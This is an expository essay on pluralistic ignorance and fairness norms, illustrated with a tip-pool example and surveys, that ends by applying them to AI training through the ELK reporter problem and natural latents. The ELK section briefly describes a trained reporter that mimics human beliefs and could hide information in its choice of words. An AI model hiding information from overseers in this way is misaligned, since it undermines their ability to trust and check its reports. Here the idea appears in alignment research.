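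People splitting a tip pool are prone to the same bias. Neuber cites a 1979 study by Messick and Sentis that asked people how to divide pay with someone who had worked more or less time than they had. Their answers tended to favour themselves. Full-shift workers who say that hours are the only fair basis for splitting tips may well believe it.

However, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, found no such bias using Krupka and Weber's method. Dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game all reported much the same norm. Paying people to match others may have made them set their own interests aside. The result may also reflect the fairly clear norm in the dictator game. Bicchieri and Chavez's participants likewise agreed about (8,2), where the norm was clear, but disagreed about the coin, where it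 was not.

### Fair offers without much punishment in Fiji

In 2003, researchers ran both games in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, whose roughly 210 residents live mainly by gardening, gathering and fishing. In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich compare the villagers with students who played the same games at Emory University in Atlanta.

| | Yasawa | Emory |
|---|---|---|
| Mean offer, dictator game | 35% | 32% |
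| Mean offer, ultimatum game | 39% | 41% |
| Responders who would reject an offer of nothing | 29% | 100% |
| Responders who would reject an offer of 10% | 15% | Over 40% |
| Offer that would earn a proposer the most | 10% | 30% |

The two groups made similar offers, but probably for different reasons. At Emory, low offers were risky, and 90% of proposers offered between 20% and 50%, a range in which their expected earnings hardly changed. Fear of rejection could explain much of this. On Yasawa, a proposer who offered 10% could expect to keep 77% of the money, yet 46% of proposers offered half.

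Afterwards, Henrich and Henrich asked roughly 20 players how much the first player should have given, using a Fijian phrase for proper behaviour. All but two said half, including people who had given less. Most also said, sometimes only after prompting, that an offer of nothing would make them sad or angry. But few would have turned it down, and about a quarter of those asked said they would accept it or have to put up with it.

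So people can disapprove of unfairness without being willing to pay to punish it. On Brennan and colleagues' definition, the villagers have a norm of equal division if enough of them know that the others disapprove too. The result counts against the view that only the threat of punishment keeps people fair, though Guala could reply that a guilty conscience is also a penalty. The evidence comes from only 35 pairs of players, and the interviewers asked people what they themselves thought was proper, not what they believed other villagers thought. Most players also couldn't say what the games reminded them of, so it is unclear which everyday rule they were applying, if any.

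### Norms and inequality across countries

Some fairness norms differ between countries, and people who have lived in two countries may know both sets. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked students born in the United States and elsewhere to rate behaviour involving tipping and punctuality. Some had to match the ratings of a student from the same university, and others those of a student from the same country. In an early account of this research, Krupka and Weber reported that foreign students gave different ratings when matching Americans than when matching people from home, and that the ratings reflected known differences between the countries. Since their answers depended on whose norm they were trying to guess, these students were evidently not just reporting their own opinions.

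The inequalities people accept also depend on their own economic position. Neuber reviews research based on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, showing that richer people are less likely to support redistribution within their own country. In countries that give foreign aid, however, richer people are more likely to support it than poorer people, who might lose by it. When Norwegian adolescents divided money between other people, those from better-off families were less inclined to equalise it. A national average can therefore hide considerable disagreement about what is fair.

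### Asking for opinions and paying for matches

Krupka and Weber gave their raters slightly contradictory instructions, which the 2008 working paper reproduces. The raters were to give their honest opinions of what was socially appropriate, meaning what most people agree is right, but they earned the bonus by matching other people's answers. Several studies since 2020 have examined whether this matters.

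König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, tried six versions of the norm-elicitation task on 1,228 Americans online. Some participants earned money for matching others' answers. The rest did not, and gave either their own view of what was appropriate or their guess at what most people would say. The ratings followed the same pattern in every version, but many participants had not understood the task. When their understanding was not checked beforehand, only 52% correctly recalled whether they had been asked for their own view or for what most people thought.

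*Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, with 751 Americans, that covered both the standard game and the bully game. Participants rated taking as worse than not giving, whichever method the researchers used. The difference was largest when the researchers asked directly how appropriate each action was, and smallest when they paid participants to match one another's answers. The direct answers also best predicted what Krupka and Weber's dictators had done. However, Huffman and colleagues interpret those answers as beliefs about what society considers appropriate, which may differ from what people privately think is fair.

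No method performs best in every comparison. In *Measuring Norms*, Bogliacino, Aycinena and Kimbrough compared three methods using other versions of the dictator game. Huffman and colleagues report that paying participants for matching answers predicted behaviour best in that comparison. *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms* (2020) adds that matching works well where people have clear expectations about what is appropriate. Otherwise, they may coordinate on something else that stands out.

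The dictator game is poorly suited to revealing the most serious problem. König-Kersting points out that people's own views in this game agree fairly well with the norm, so different questions will tend to get the same answer. The methods should give different answers in a group whose members are wrong about each other's views.

Suppose a researcher visits the second restaurant, where most of the staff are wrong about one another's opinions. When the researcher asks them in confidence which split is fair, 18 of the 20 say a split by hours. If the researcher instead pays £5 to anyone who matches the most common answer, the 17 who think most of their colleagues favour equal shares will probably answer equal shares. That would make it the most common answer, so all 17 would collect the £5 despite being wrong about their colleagues' opinions.

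Bicchieri and Xiao introduced a method in 2009 that would expose this mistake. They ask people for their own opinions, then pay others for correctly guessing the most common one. The 17 would wrongly guess equal shares and earn nothing.

Matching can even produce an answer that hardly anyone thinks their colleagues favour. Once the 17 have each read the manager's survey alone, they no longer think their colleagues favour equal shares, but each still expects the others to answer "equal shares" and so answers the same way.

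| What the researcher asks | Most common answer before the survey | Most common answer after each has read it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Which split do you think is fair? | Hours | Hours |
| Which split do most of your colleagues think is fair? | Equal shares | Hours |
| Which split is fair? (£5 for matching the most common answer) | Equal shares | Equal shares |

Before the survey, the matching method correctly identifies equal shares as the norm under Bicchieri's definition, but under Brennan and colleagues' definition it records a shared mistake as a norm. A researcher with only the matched answers could not tell this restaurant from one where all 20 sincerely favour equal shares.

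## When a group misreads its own norm

In the second restaurant, 18 of the 20 staff privately think a split by hours is fair, yet 17 believe that most of their colleagues favour equal shares. A group can get into this state without anyone planning it:

1. A full-shift worker doubts that £60 is a fair share but takes it anyway, because asking for £80 might look greedy.
2. Most of the others have the same doubt and do the same.
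3. Each of them sees 19 colleagues take £60 without complaint and assumes that they are content.
4. The doubters now feel outnumbered, so they have more reason to keep quiet, and their silence misleads the others.
5. If somebody does complain, colleagues who privately agree may join in telling that person off. The disapproval that everyone feared is then real.

The third step is odd, because the doubters know from their own case that people can take £60 quietly without approving. Yet people often assume that others conform out of conviction, even when they see their own conformity as a compromise. This differs from herd behaviour, in which people copy others because they think the others know better (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009, *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*). A new waiter who takes £60 because he assumes the staff have worked out what is fair is following the herd. The 17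 think they already know what is fair and want to avoid disapproval.

A group's mistake about its own norm should be worst where people avoid the subject, because talking would expose the mistake. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found this pattern when they asked Saudi men whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Men who often discussed the question with male friends and relatives judged other men's opinions fairly accurately, while men who rarely discussed it were far off. The survey doesn't show whether the silence or the misjudgment came first, since men who expect disapproval may avoid the subject.

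### Enforcing a rule one rejects

It is harder to explain why people enforce a rule they dislike than why they obey it. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) suggest in *The Emperor's Dilemma* that they do it to look sincere. People who follow a rule to fit in may worry that others can tell, and criticising someone who breaks it is an easy way to pass for a believer.

Willer and colleagues tested this by having 52 students taste three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Cups A and B held the same wine, and cup C held that wine with vinegar added. Each student first saw the grades of four other tasters, who praised A and mostly ranked B below even the vinegary C. After the student had graded the wines, a fifth taster gave A and B the same grade. A computer had generated all five tasters' grades. Of the 51 students whose data remained, 27 went along with the group and graded B below A.

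The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. Half believed that everyone would see the grades, and half believed that the grades were anonymous. Students who had gone along with the group graded the lone dissenter below the other tasters when they thought the grades were public, but above them when they thought the grades were anonymous. Students who had not gone along graded the dissenter higher in both cases.

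Since the people who graded in public were chosen at random, the audience probably caused the difference, and the conformers' private grades suggest that the group had not really persuaded them. However, the experiment had only 27 conformers, divided between the two conditions. Giving a stranger a bad grade also has milder consequences than quarrelling with someone on the same shift.

Enforcing a norm makes people look sincere only if others take the enforcement at face value. In another experiment, Willer and colleagues found that observers do take enforcers for genuine supporters of the norm. But Kim and Zuckerman Sivan argue in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that audiences often suspect enforcers' motives. If they are right, others may start to think that a waiter who denounces every colleague who asks for £80 is hiding something.

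### When one dissenter is enough

Whether a single objection can end an unpopular norm depends largely on whether people really enforce it. Centola and colleagues built a model that makes this precise. The pressure on a person to follow the rule is

P = (E₊ − E₋) / N

where N is the number of other people the person can see, E₊ is how many of them press others to follow the rule, and E₋ is how many press others to break it. Someone who privately opposes the rule has a conviction S, between 0 and 1, and K is the extra cost of telling other people off. This person follows the rule if P is greater than S, and also enforces it if P is greater than S + K.

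To apply this to the second restaurant, let K be 0.125, the value Centola and colleagues use, and let S be 0.25 for each of the 18 doubters. A doubter then takes equal shares if P is above 0.25 and enforces them if P is above 0.375. Suppose the two workers who sincerely favour equal shares always enforce them. Everyone can see all 19 of their colleagues.

Suppose first that these two are the only enforcers, and that the 18 take £60 because they wrongly expect everyone to object if they don't. One Saturday a full-shift worker takes £80 and argues for it. Two colleagues object and 17 say nothing. Each of the other doubters now sees a pressure of (2 − 1)/19, or about 0.05, which is far too little to keep them following the norm, so a single dissenter has ended it.

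Now suppose that the doubters enforce equal shares too. Some of them agree to claim shares by hours and argue for it whatever happens. The pressure on each remaining doubter depends on how many have done so:

| Open dissenters | Pressure on each other doubter | What the other doubters do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (18 − 1)/19 = 0.89 | Keep enforcing equal shares |
| 5 | (14 − 5)/19 = 0.47 | Keep enforcing equal shares |
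| 6 | (13 − 6)/19 = 0.37 | Stop enforcing, then join the dissenters |

With six dissenters, the pressure falls just below 0.375, so the other 12 doubters stop telling people off. Only the two sincere believers still enforce the rule, and the pressure drops to (2 − 6)/19, or −0.21. The 12 then claim shares by hours too. It therefore takes six dissenters to overturn the norm, and five have no effect, even though the staff's private opinions are the same in both cases. Those opinions are also the same as in the restaurant where one dissenter was enough.

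The model also suggests how such enforcement might start. Centola and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, almost all of whom opposed a norm. When each person could see only eight neighbours, five believers scattered at random had no effect, but believers placed next to one another could set off near-universal enforcement. A doubter with three believers among those eight neighbours faces a pressure of 3/8, enough to turn about two-thirds of the doubters in the simulation into enforcers. These new enforcers then put pressure on their own neighbours. When everyone could see everyone else, believers had to make up about a third of the population to set off enforcement on that scale.

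By this reasoning, two believers could not have imposed equal shares on a staff of 20 who all work in one room, because they would exert a pressure of only 2/19. More plausibly, most of the staff once favoured equal shares. As people left or changed their minds, the remaining believers went on defending the rule.

### Hiding an opinion and misjudging other people's

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misstating one's preferences in public because of how others would react. It often occurs with pluralistic ignorance, but either can occur without the other. If all 20 workers hate a manager's rule, know that the others hate it too, and praise it for fear of losing shifts, they are falsifying their preferences without misjudging anyone. If they take their envelopes and never discuss the rule, they may misjudge one another's views without having said anything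 false.

Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, set out the three kinds of benefit that Kuran thinks people weigh up:

- intrinsic utility, which comes from the outcome itself;
- reputational utility, which comes from how others respond to what a person says;
- expressive utility, which comes from being sincere.

Kuran leaves intrinsic utility, the benefit a person gets from the outcome itself, out of his account of how norms change, because one person's words will hardly affect that outcome. This reasoning is more convincing for a country than for a restaurant, where one person's words are more likely to make a difference.

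Suppose a worker who favours shares based on hours values speaking honestly at £4. Each colleague the worker expects to approve adds 50p, and each one expected to disapprove subtracts 50p. If the worker believes that 14 of the 19 colleagues favour equal shares, speaking up is worth £4 + £2.50 − £7, or −50p, so the worker keeps quiet. If the worker believes that only 13 do, speaking up is worth 50p. Changing the worker's belief about one colleague is therefore enough to make the worker speak up, even though the worker's own opinion stays the same.

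One such change can set off others. Suppose the 18 workers who favour hours differ only in how many colleagues must speak up before they will. One needs nobody, another needs one colleague, another needs two, and so on up to 17. The first speaks, the second follows, and eventually all 18 speak. But if the worker who needed one colleague needs two instead, the first speaks and nobody follows. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point in 1978 about crowds and riots. Even a perfect survey of private opinion would give the same results in both versions of the restaurant.

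Ross and Wang argue that norms sustained by preference falsification tend to collapse suddenly, as support for the communist governments of Eastern Europe did in the late 1980s. An election can also reveal hidden opinions. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) found that Donald Trump's rise and victory in 2016 made Americans more willing to express anti-immigrant views in public.

Ross and Wang expect slower change when people are merely ignorant of one another's views. Their main example is student drinking. A student who thinks that everyone else drinks heavily may never have praised heavy drinking or even formed an opinion about whether people ought to do it. Such a student has no hidden opinion to reveal and must learn what others do and think. But Ross and Wang accept that ignorance can also end quickly if everyone hears the truth from a source they trust, so speed is not a reliable test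 of which condition a group was in. In the second restaurant, the manager could be that source by reading the survey aloud.

### Student drinking

In the best-known study of pluralistic ignorance, published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked 132 Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On a scale from 1 to 11, their ratings averaged 5.3 for themselves and 7.0 for the average student.

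Students can't, on average, be less comfortable than the average student, so some of them must have been wrong. But a difference between averages doesn't show how many. It could come from a small mistake by nearly everyone or a large one by a minority. The average comfort rating of 5.3 is also near the middle of the scale, so it doesn't show that most students rejected heavy drinking.

Many campuses have tried to reduce drinking by correcting students' misperceptions of their peers' drinking norms. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) had new students discuss either pluralistic ignorance or how individuals make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, students in the first group reported drinking less than those in the second. Perkins (2002) reviewed several pilot studies and campus experiments and concluded that correcting these misperceptions had a substantial benefit.

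*Studies Find Social Norms Strategy Reduces Drinking at Colleges* reports that campaigns aimed at athletes at six colleges cut the number who drank more than once a week by 32%. It also reports that Henry Wechsler of the Harvard School of Public Health found no decline in how often or how much students drank at colleges that used the approach. Colleges adopt these campaigns for their own reasons, so comparing those that did with those that didn't is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, whether or not the comparison shows an effect.

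Nearly all this research relies on what students say about their own drinking. In one survey discussed by The Society Pages, 21% of students said they had drunk alcohol 10 to 29 times in the past month, but students thought that more than half of their peers had. If students under-reported their own drinking, their guesses about others may have been closer to the truth than they appear. Students who have just heard from a campaign that their peers drink moderately may also under-report their own drinking.

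### Saudi men and women's work

Bursztyn and colleagues went further than most by checking whether people answered honestly and measuring what happened after a correction. In 2017 they recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and surveyed them in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew half of the others in the room.

In an anonymous survey of men, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many of the others had agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

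This is a milder mistake than the one in the second restaurant, where the 17 workers mistake a majority for a minority. The men's median guess was 67%, which was too low, but at least half of them knew that most of the others agreed. Still, a man who thinks that a third of his neighbours would disapprove if his wife took a job has some reason to hesitate.

The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figures for their group. All the men then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers reached about three-quarters of the men for a phone interview.

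| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, and the later figures are based on what the husbands reported. They also don't show whether the wives applied because their husbands had changed their minds about the neighbours or because more of them were receiving job listings.

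Sign-ups rose from 21% to 34% among men whose guesses had been too low or exactly right, but fell slightly, from 31% to 28%, among those who had guessed too high. This difference is some evidence that the correction itself mattered, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The correction partly lasted. When the researchers telephoned later, men who had heard the true figures guessed that 57% of people in their neighbourhood would support women working, while the others guessed 44%. Both guesses were far below the 87% who had agreed in the survey.

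The men may have said only what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men across the country. They gave some of them a list of opinions and asked only how many they agreed with. For a random group, the list also included the statement about women working. The difference between the groups' average counts shows what share of the men agreed with that statement, without exposing anyone's answer. By this method 80% agreed, compared with 82% when asked directly.

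In another experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Among women who heard nothing about men's opinions, 18% chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women who first learned that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the underestimation among male and female students at King Saud University, also in Riyadh. But questions about how women's work affects the family produced a very different pattern. A man can think women should be allowed to work and still disapprove of a mother who does. So the size of a misperception depends on which opinion the researchers ask about.

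### Surveys of many countries

In *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 66,000 people in 60 countries. They asked some whether women should be free to work outside the home, and others whether governments and companies should give women priority when hiring for leadership positions. Everyone then guessed how many out of 100 men and how many out of 100 women in their country would agree.

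On average across 60 countries, 91.3% of people supported women's freedom to work. People underestimated this support in every country, by an average of 20.6 percentage points. Support for giving women priority averaged 66.6%, and people underestimated it by 9 points on average, though they overestimated it in 20 countries.

Much of this looks like a pull towards the middle. Someone who has no idea how others would answer may say 50. In a country where 90% agree, that person's guess will be far too low, and where 30% agree it will be too high. For the question about priority in hiring, the line that best fits the 60 countries is

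average guess = 41 + 0.25 × actual support

with both measured in percentage points. In the Czech Republic, where support was 28%, the line predicts a guess of 48%, and the actual average was about 47%. In India, where support was 94%, it predicts 64%, and the actual average was 63%. People in these two countries gave fairly similar guesses about very different populations.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this overweighting the minority view, and suggest it could arise because news coverage gives both sides equal time or because people remember how things used to be. But they acknowledge that random errors in the answers would also flatten the line. Someone a third of the way through a telephone interview may say "about half" to mean "I don't know". It would then be misleading to conclude that people hold a firm but false belief about their neighbours.

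Dishonest answers seem a less likely explanation. In nearly every country, people's answers did not depend on whether the interviewer was a man or a woman. Answers were also similar whether people were asked how many others would "say" they agree or how many would "truly" agree.

A pull towards the middle can't fully explain the results of another survey, which asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about global warming as part of the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022. Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of others in their country would do so. If the true figure is 69%, a pull towards 50% should still leave the average guess above 50%.

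However, people can easily promise money to an interviewer. If many of the 69% would not pay, the guesses may have been closer to the truth than they appear. In a separate American sample, people who said they would give 1% donated 43% more to a climate charity than those who said they wouldn't. Stated willingness is therefore related to actual giving, but this doesn't show that 69% of people would give the money every month.

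The survey also measured support for a norm, and 86% agreed that people in their country should try to fight global warming. But it did not ask people to guess that figure. The gap between 69% and 43% concerns what people would do, so it is not direct evidence that they misjudge what others think is right.

People who expected more of their fellow citizens to contribute were also more willing to contribute themselves. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess went with a 0.46-point increase in the probability that the person would give. This correlation isn't enough to calculate how much money a correction would raise. People tend to assume that others are like themselves, so being willing to give could lead them to guess high.

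### Fairness, pay and redistribution

There is little direct evidence that people in a group misjudge one another's views about fairness. Some comes from Bicchieri and Chavez's laboratory experiment, in which proposers overestimated how many responders would call the coin flip fair. But those groups existed for only about an hour and had no established norm to misread.

Among the large surveys, the question about hiring women first is the most relevant to fairness, because it concerns who should get a desirable position. Bursztyn and colleagues followed it up with a study of 1,995 Americans. Among people with the same opinion of the policy, those who thought it had more support were more likely to sign a petition for it and to donate to an organisation that promotes women's leadership. But when participants imagined choosing between two equally qualified candidates, their guesses about others'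 support made no clear difference once the researchers took participants' own opinions into account. That may be because nobody else would see the choice, though the study did not test this explanation.

In *What Others Need*, Lepinteur and Powdthavee (2025) asked 1,074 Americans how much income they would need to be highly satisfied with life, and how much they thought others would need. About 85% underestimated what others said they needed. In two further experiments with about 1,600 people each, the researchers told some participants the true figures. Those participants raised their estimates substantially, but on average they became no more supportive of higher taxes on top earners, a universal basic income or government action on inequality. They also gave no more to charity.

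The average combines a rise in support for redistribution among people who found the information believable and relevant with a fall of similar size among those who dismissed it. But the researchers measured people's judgements of the information after giving it to them, and those who already favoured redistribution may have been readier to believe that others need more money. In that case, believing it did not cause their support.

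The two groups learned different kinds of facts, which helps explain why the American result differs from the one in Riyadh. The Saudi men learned that their neighbours would disapprove less than they feared, which removed a reason not to do something many of them already supported. The Americans learned how much income other people say they need, which is a fact about welfare as those people see it. Nobody told them what other Americans think is a fair distribution, so we can infer little from the result about what would happen if a group discovered that it had misread its own fairness norm. For a closer test, researchers could ask the staff of real restaurants, in confidence, which split of tips they think is fair and which they think their colleagues favour. The researchers could then announce the results at a meeting in some restaurants but not in others, and see how each staff divides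 the next Saturday's tips.

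## Why a trained model may learn one concept where there are two

A confidential survey of restaurants would show researchers both what each staff privately think is fair and what they think their colleagues favour. Developers who train AI models rarely have both kinds of data. They mostly have text that people wrote in public, and ratings from people who judge fairness by what they have seen and heard. If a group has misread its own norm, the text and the ratings are likely to contain the same mistake, and a model can do well in training by learning that mistake.

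### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues describe the problem in terms of a reporter, a component that developers add to a predictive model to answer questions about what the model represents. People write questions they can answer with confidence, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The developers hope it will also answer correctly when people can't tell what happened, such as when a thief has tampered with a vault's camera.

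Two different reporters can pass this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The predictor might represent what occupies each point in space, while a guard thinks only "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", so the translator finds the diamond's position and picks the phrase that fits. A human simulator uses much less of the predictor. It works out what a person who saw the footage and the planned actions would believe, and reports that even when the person should believe something else.

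Suppose a predictor trained on a restaurant's messages represents which split each of the 20 workers privately favours. If someone asks whether most of the staff think equal shares are fair, a direct translator counts those private views, while a human simulator predicts what an ordinary observer would answer. In the second restaurant, 18 of the 20 privately favour a split by hours, but everyone takes £60 without complaint, so the observer would answer yes.

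If every training label is correct, the two reporters get the same score, so which one training produces depends on something else, such as which is simpler. With language models, training may favor the simulator, because a model that predicts text already has to predict what people will say about fairness, and a reporter could reuse that part of it. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together.

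In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among 197 proposals and a way each could fail. One idea, which suits norms particularly well, is to reward a reporter for giving different answers about situations that look the same from outside, such as the second restaurant and one where all 20 sincerely favour equal shares. A direct translator would distinguish them, and a human simulator normally would not. But a simulator could earn the reward by using the predictor's internal numbers to pick at random among the sets of private opinions that fit what an observer would see. Its answers about the two restaurants would then differ without being more accurate.

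Another idea is to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with a different task. For a restaurant, that task might be predicting a secret ballot. However, the reporter could pass on useful information through its choice of words while still giving the answers people expect. Developers can restrict the wording, but the Alignment Research Center describes subtler ways to hide information. These counterexamples show that a method could fail in unfavourable conditions, not that trained models usually become simulators.

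### A thousand tip pools

Mistaken labels make the problem worse. Suppose a developer collects data on 1,000 workplaces that pool tips and wants a model to predict whether equal sharing is the norm in each. By Brennan and co-authors' definition, the norm is in force when enough of the staff think equal shares are right and enough of them know this. In 950 workplaces, the norm in force and the perceived norm agree. In the other 50, as in the second restaurant, the staff believe they have a norm of equal shares, but hardly anyone privately supports it.

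The developer could train on labels from workers who share the misperception, or from private surveys. This is how a reporter of the perceived norm and a reporter of the norm in force would score:

| Source of the labels | Reporter of the perceived norm | Reporter of the norm in force |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who share the misperception | 100% | 95% |
| Private surveys in all 1,000 workplaces | 95% | 100% |
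| Private surveys in a random 100, workers in the other 900 | 99.5% | 95.5% |

Training on the workers' labels penalises 50 correct answers from the model that reports the norm in force. More labels of the same kind would not help, because a million workplaces would produce 50,000 such penalties. A more capable model would not help either, because it would only fit the labels more closely.

A shared misperception causes harm because it follows a rule, which a human simulator can learn. If the workers had instead ticked the wrong box at random in 50 cases, no simple rule would predict which cases, and both reporters would lose about the same number of points.

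Christiano and colleagues give an idea of how few systematic errors training can tolerate. If a direct translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, the error rate should be well below one in 10,000, and here it is one in 20. They are fairly optimistic about wrong labels all the same, and suggest several remedies:

- Developers could penalise only those answers that a labeller is confident are wrong. This does little for the tip pools, because the workers are confident.
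- A second AI system could point out how a labeller might be mistaken. It could ask a worker, "Do you think equal shares are fair yourself? Has a colleague ever told you that they do?" If the worker then became unsure, the developer could drop the case.
- Developers could find the few examples that most affect the trained reporter and label them again more carefully. For a workplace, that means running a survey.

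Extra care also helps less here than in the vault. A guard who studies the footage for longer may notice a flicker at the edge of the screen, but a waiter still doesn't know what his colleagues think after puzzling for longer over their silence.

Private surveys solve the problem only if the developer asks people what they think is right and what they know about one another's opinions, because Brennan and co-authors' definition of a norm depends on both. A survey of opinions alone could lead the developer to record a norm of splitting by hours in the second restaurant, which has no norm under that definition.

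Bicchieri's definition of a norm depends on what people expect of one another. By that definition, equal shares may be the norm in those 50 workplaces too, and the workers' labels may have been right. A model that reports the perceived norm is then right about the norm, but its answers would mislead anyone who took them as evidence of what the staff privately want. So a developer has to choose a definition before deciding which labels to collect.

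Training on the mixed labels in the table's last row could favour a model with two concepts if each question makes clear whether the answer comes from workers or from a survey. A model that represents both the actual norm and what the staff believe it to be could use whichever the question calls for and score 100%. That is only half a percentage point better than a model that reports just the perceived norm, so training might not produce the two-concept model if the second concept is hard to learn. The developer could widen this gap by surveying more of the workplaces where people avoid talking about tips, since misperceptions are probably most common there.

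### What public text reveals

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text before anyone rates their answers. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a way to think about which concepts such data supports. A latent is something a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. They call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the latent is known, the parts of the data give no further information about one another.
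- Redundancy: each part of the data is enough on its own to work out the latent.

For two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ, the conditions are

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

where H is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part, measured in bits. In practice both conditions usually hold only approximately. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is a good example. Any small region of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in a distant one.

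Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that meets the mediation condition, then a natural latent in one is a function of the other's latent. The other model's latent must capture everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. This includes the natural latent, since it can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. The result is not guaranteed for latents that are not natural.

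The theorem does not show that a neural network will represent natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will often do so, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that captures everything the parts share. They point out that some data has no natural latent.

Applying this to norms rests on reasoning rather than experiment. If everything the staff of the second restaurant wrote to one another about tips in a year were divided into two halves, a reader of either half could tell that the staff treat equal shares as their rule. The perceived norm therefore meets the redundancy condition. If nobody ever hints at private doubts, it roughly meets the mediation condition too, because the halves have nothing else about the norm in common. The staff's private opinions are not a natural latent, since neither half reveals them. There is therefore good reason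 to expect a model trained on these messages to represent the perceived norm, but no reason to expect it to represent the doubts.

But people do let their doubts slip. Suppose that where everyone sincerely favours equal shares, one message about tips in 100 grumbles about them, and that in the second restaurant two in 100 do. How much this reveals depends on how many messages there are:

| Messages in each half | Sincere staff | Second restaurant |
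|---|---|---|
| 50 | No grumbles in 61% of halves | No grumbles in 36% of halves |
| 5,000 | About 50 grumbles | About 100 grumbles |

With 50 messages, a reader could easily mistake one restaurant for the other. With 5,000, chance would rarely change the number of grumbles by more than about 20, so a reader could tell the restaurants apart from either half of the messages. The perceived norm would no longer meet the mediation condition, because many grumbles in one half would predict many in the other. A natural latent for this larger collection would have to include both the perceived norm and the amount of private doubt.

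So the same slight tendency to reveal private opinions could go unnoticed in one restaurant's messages but be obvious in the writing of a whole country. Whether public text mainly supports the perceived norm depends on how much private opinion people reveal in it and how much of that text the model is trained on.

Some habits of speech limit how much people's messages reveal about their private views. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that people usually express a preference by naming only their top choice, as in "this is how we do it around here". Suppose half of a staff prefer equal shares and half prefer a split by hours, but everyone's second choice is to divide half the pot equally and half by hours. Their messages would mention the two rival rules and never the compromise they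 could all accept. People who doubt a rule but criticise dissenters to look sincere hide even more, because their messages read as support for the rule.

On the other side, there are at least three kinds of text in which private opinions appear:

- **Anonymous writing.** Someone who posts "we all pretend to like the pool" on a forum for hospitality workers describes the private opinion and the public one in a single sentence. But people with grievances probably post more than contented people do, so a model that simply counted such posts would overestimate the doubt.
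- **Surveys.** In the Saudi study, men's own views differed from their guesses about other men's, and a model can't reproduce that result with only one number for support. But surveys mostly cover national questions, and hardly any cover a particular workplace.
- **Later confessions.** After an unpopular rule collapses, people write that they never believed in it. A model that has also read what they wrote earlier can compare the two. These accounts arrive too late to help with a norm that still holds, though, and once opinion has changed, people have a reason to exaggerate their earlier doubts.

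A model trained on a large part of the internet probably has enough evidence to distinguish what people think from what they believe others think, because novels, gossip and psychology textbooks would be hard to predict without that distinction. It may still lack the evidence to apply the distinction to a particular staff of 20. If it has only a few dozen messages about the tip pool, the perceived norm may be its best guess at what the staff think, and it could give the same answer as a model that had never learned the distinction.

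### Four possible targets

Even if a model represents all these things separately, its designer must still decide which of them should guide its actions. Suppose the owner of the second restaurant asks an AI system to divide Saturday's £1,200 fairly. The right answer depends on what the designer meant by "fairly". The table compares this restaurant's staff with the ten men and ten women who all sincerely accept that a woman should get half a man's share.

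| What the system follows | Second restaurant | Staff who accept half shares for women |
|---|---|---|
| Private attitudes | £80 for a full shift, £30 for a short one | £80 for men, £40 for women |
| The perceived norm | £60 each | £80 for men, £40 for women |
| What people would accept if informed | Probably £80 and £30, possibly a compromise | Depends on whether any information would change their minds |
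| A moral standard | Depends on the standard | £60 each if they do the same work, on most standards |

A system that follows private attitudes gives the second restaurant the split that 18 of its 20 workers think fair. At least six of the eight short-shift workers favour it, although it costs them £30 a night, so support doesn't come only from those who gain. But the change would come without warning to short-shift workers who had counted on £60, and most of the staff would think the system had sided with a greedy minority. Nobody would have had a chance to discuss the change first, and the staff might want that chance even if they would have ended up with the same rule.

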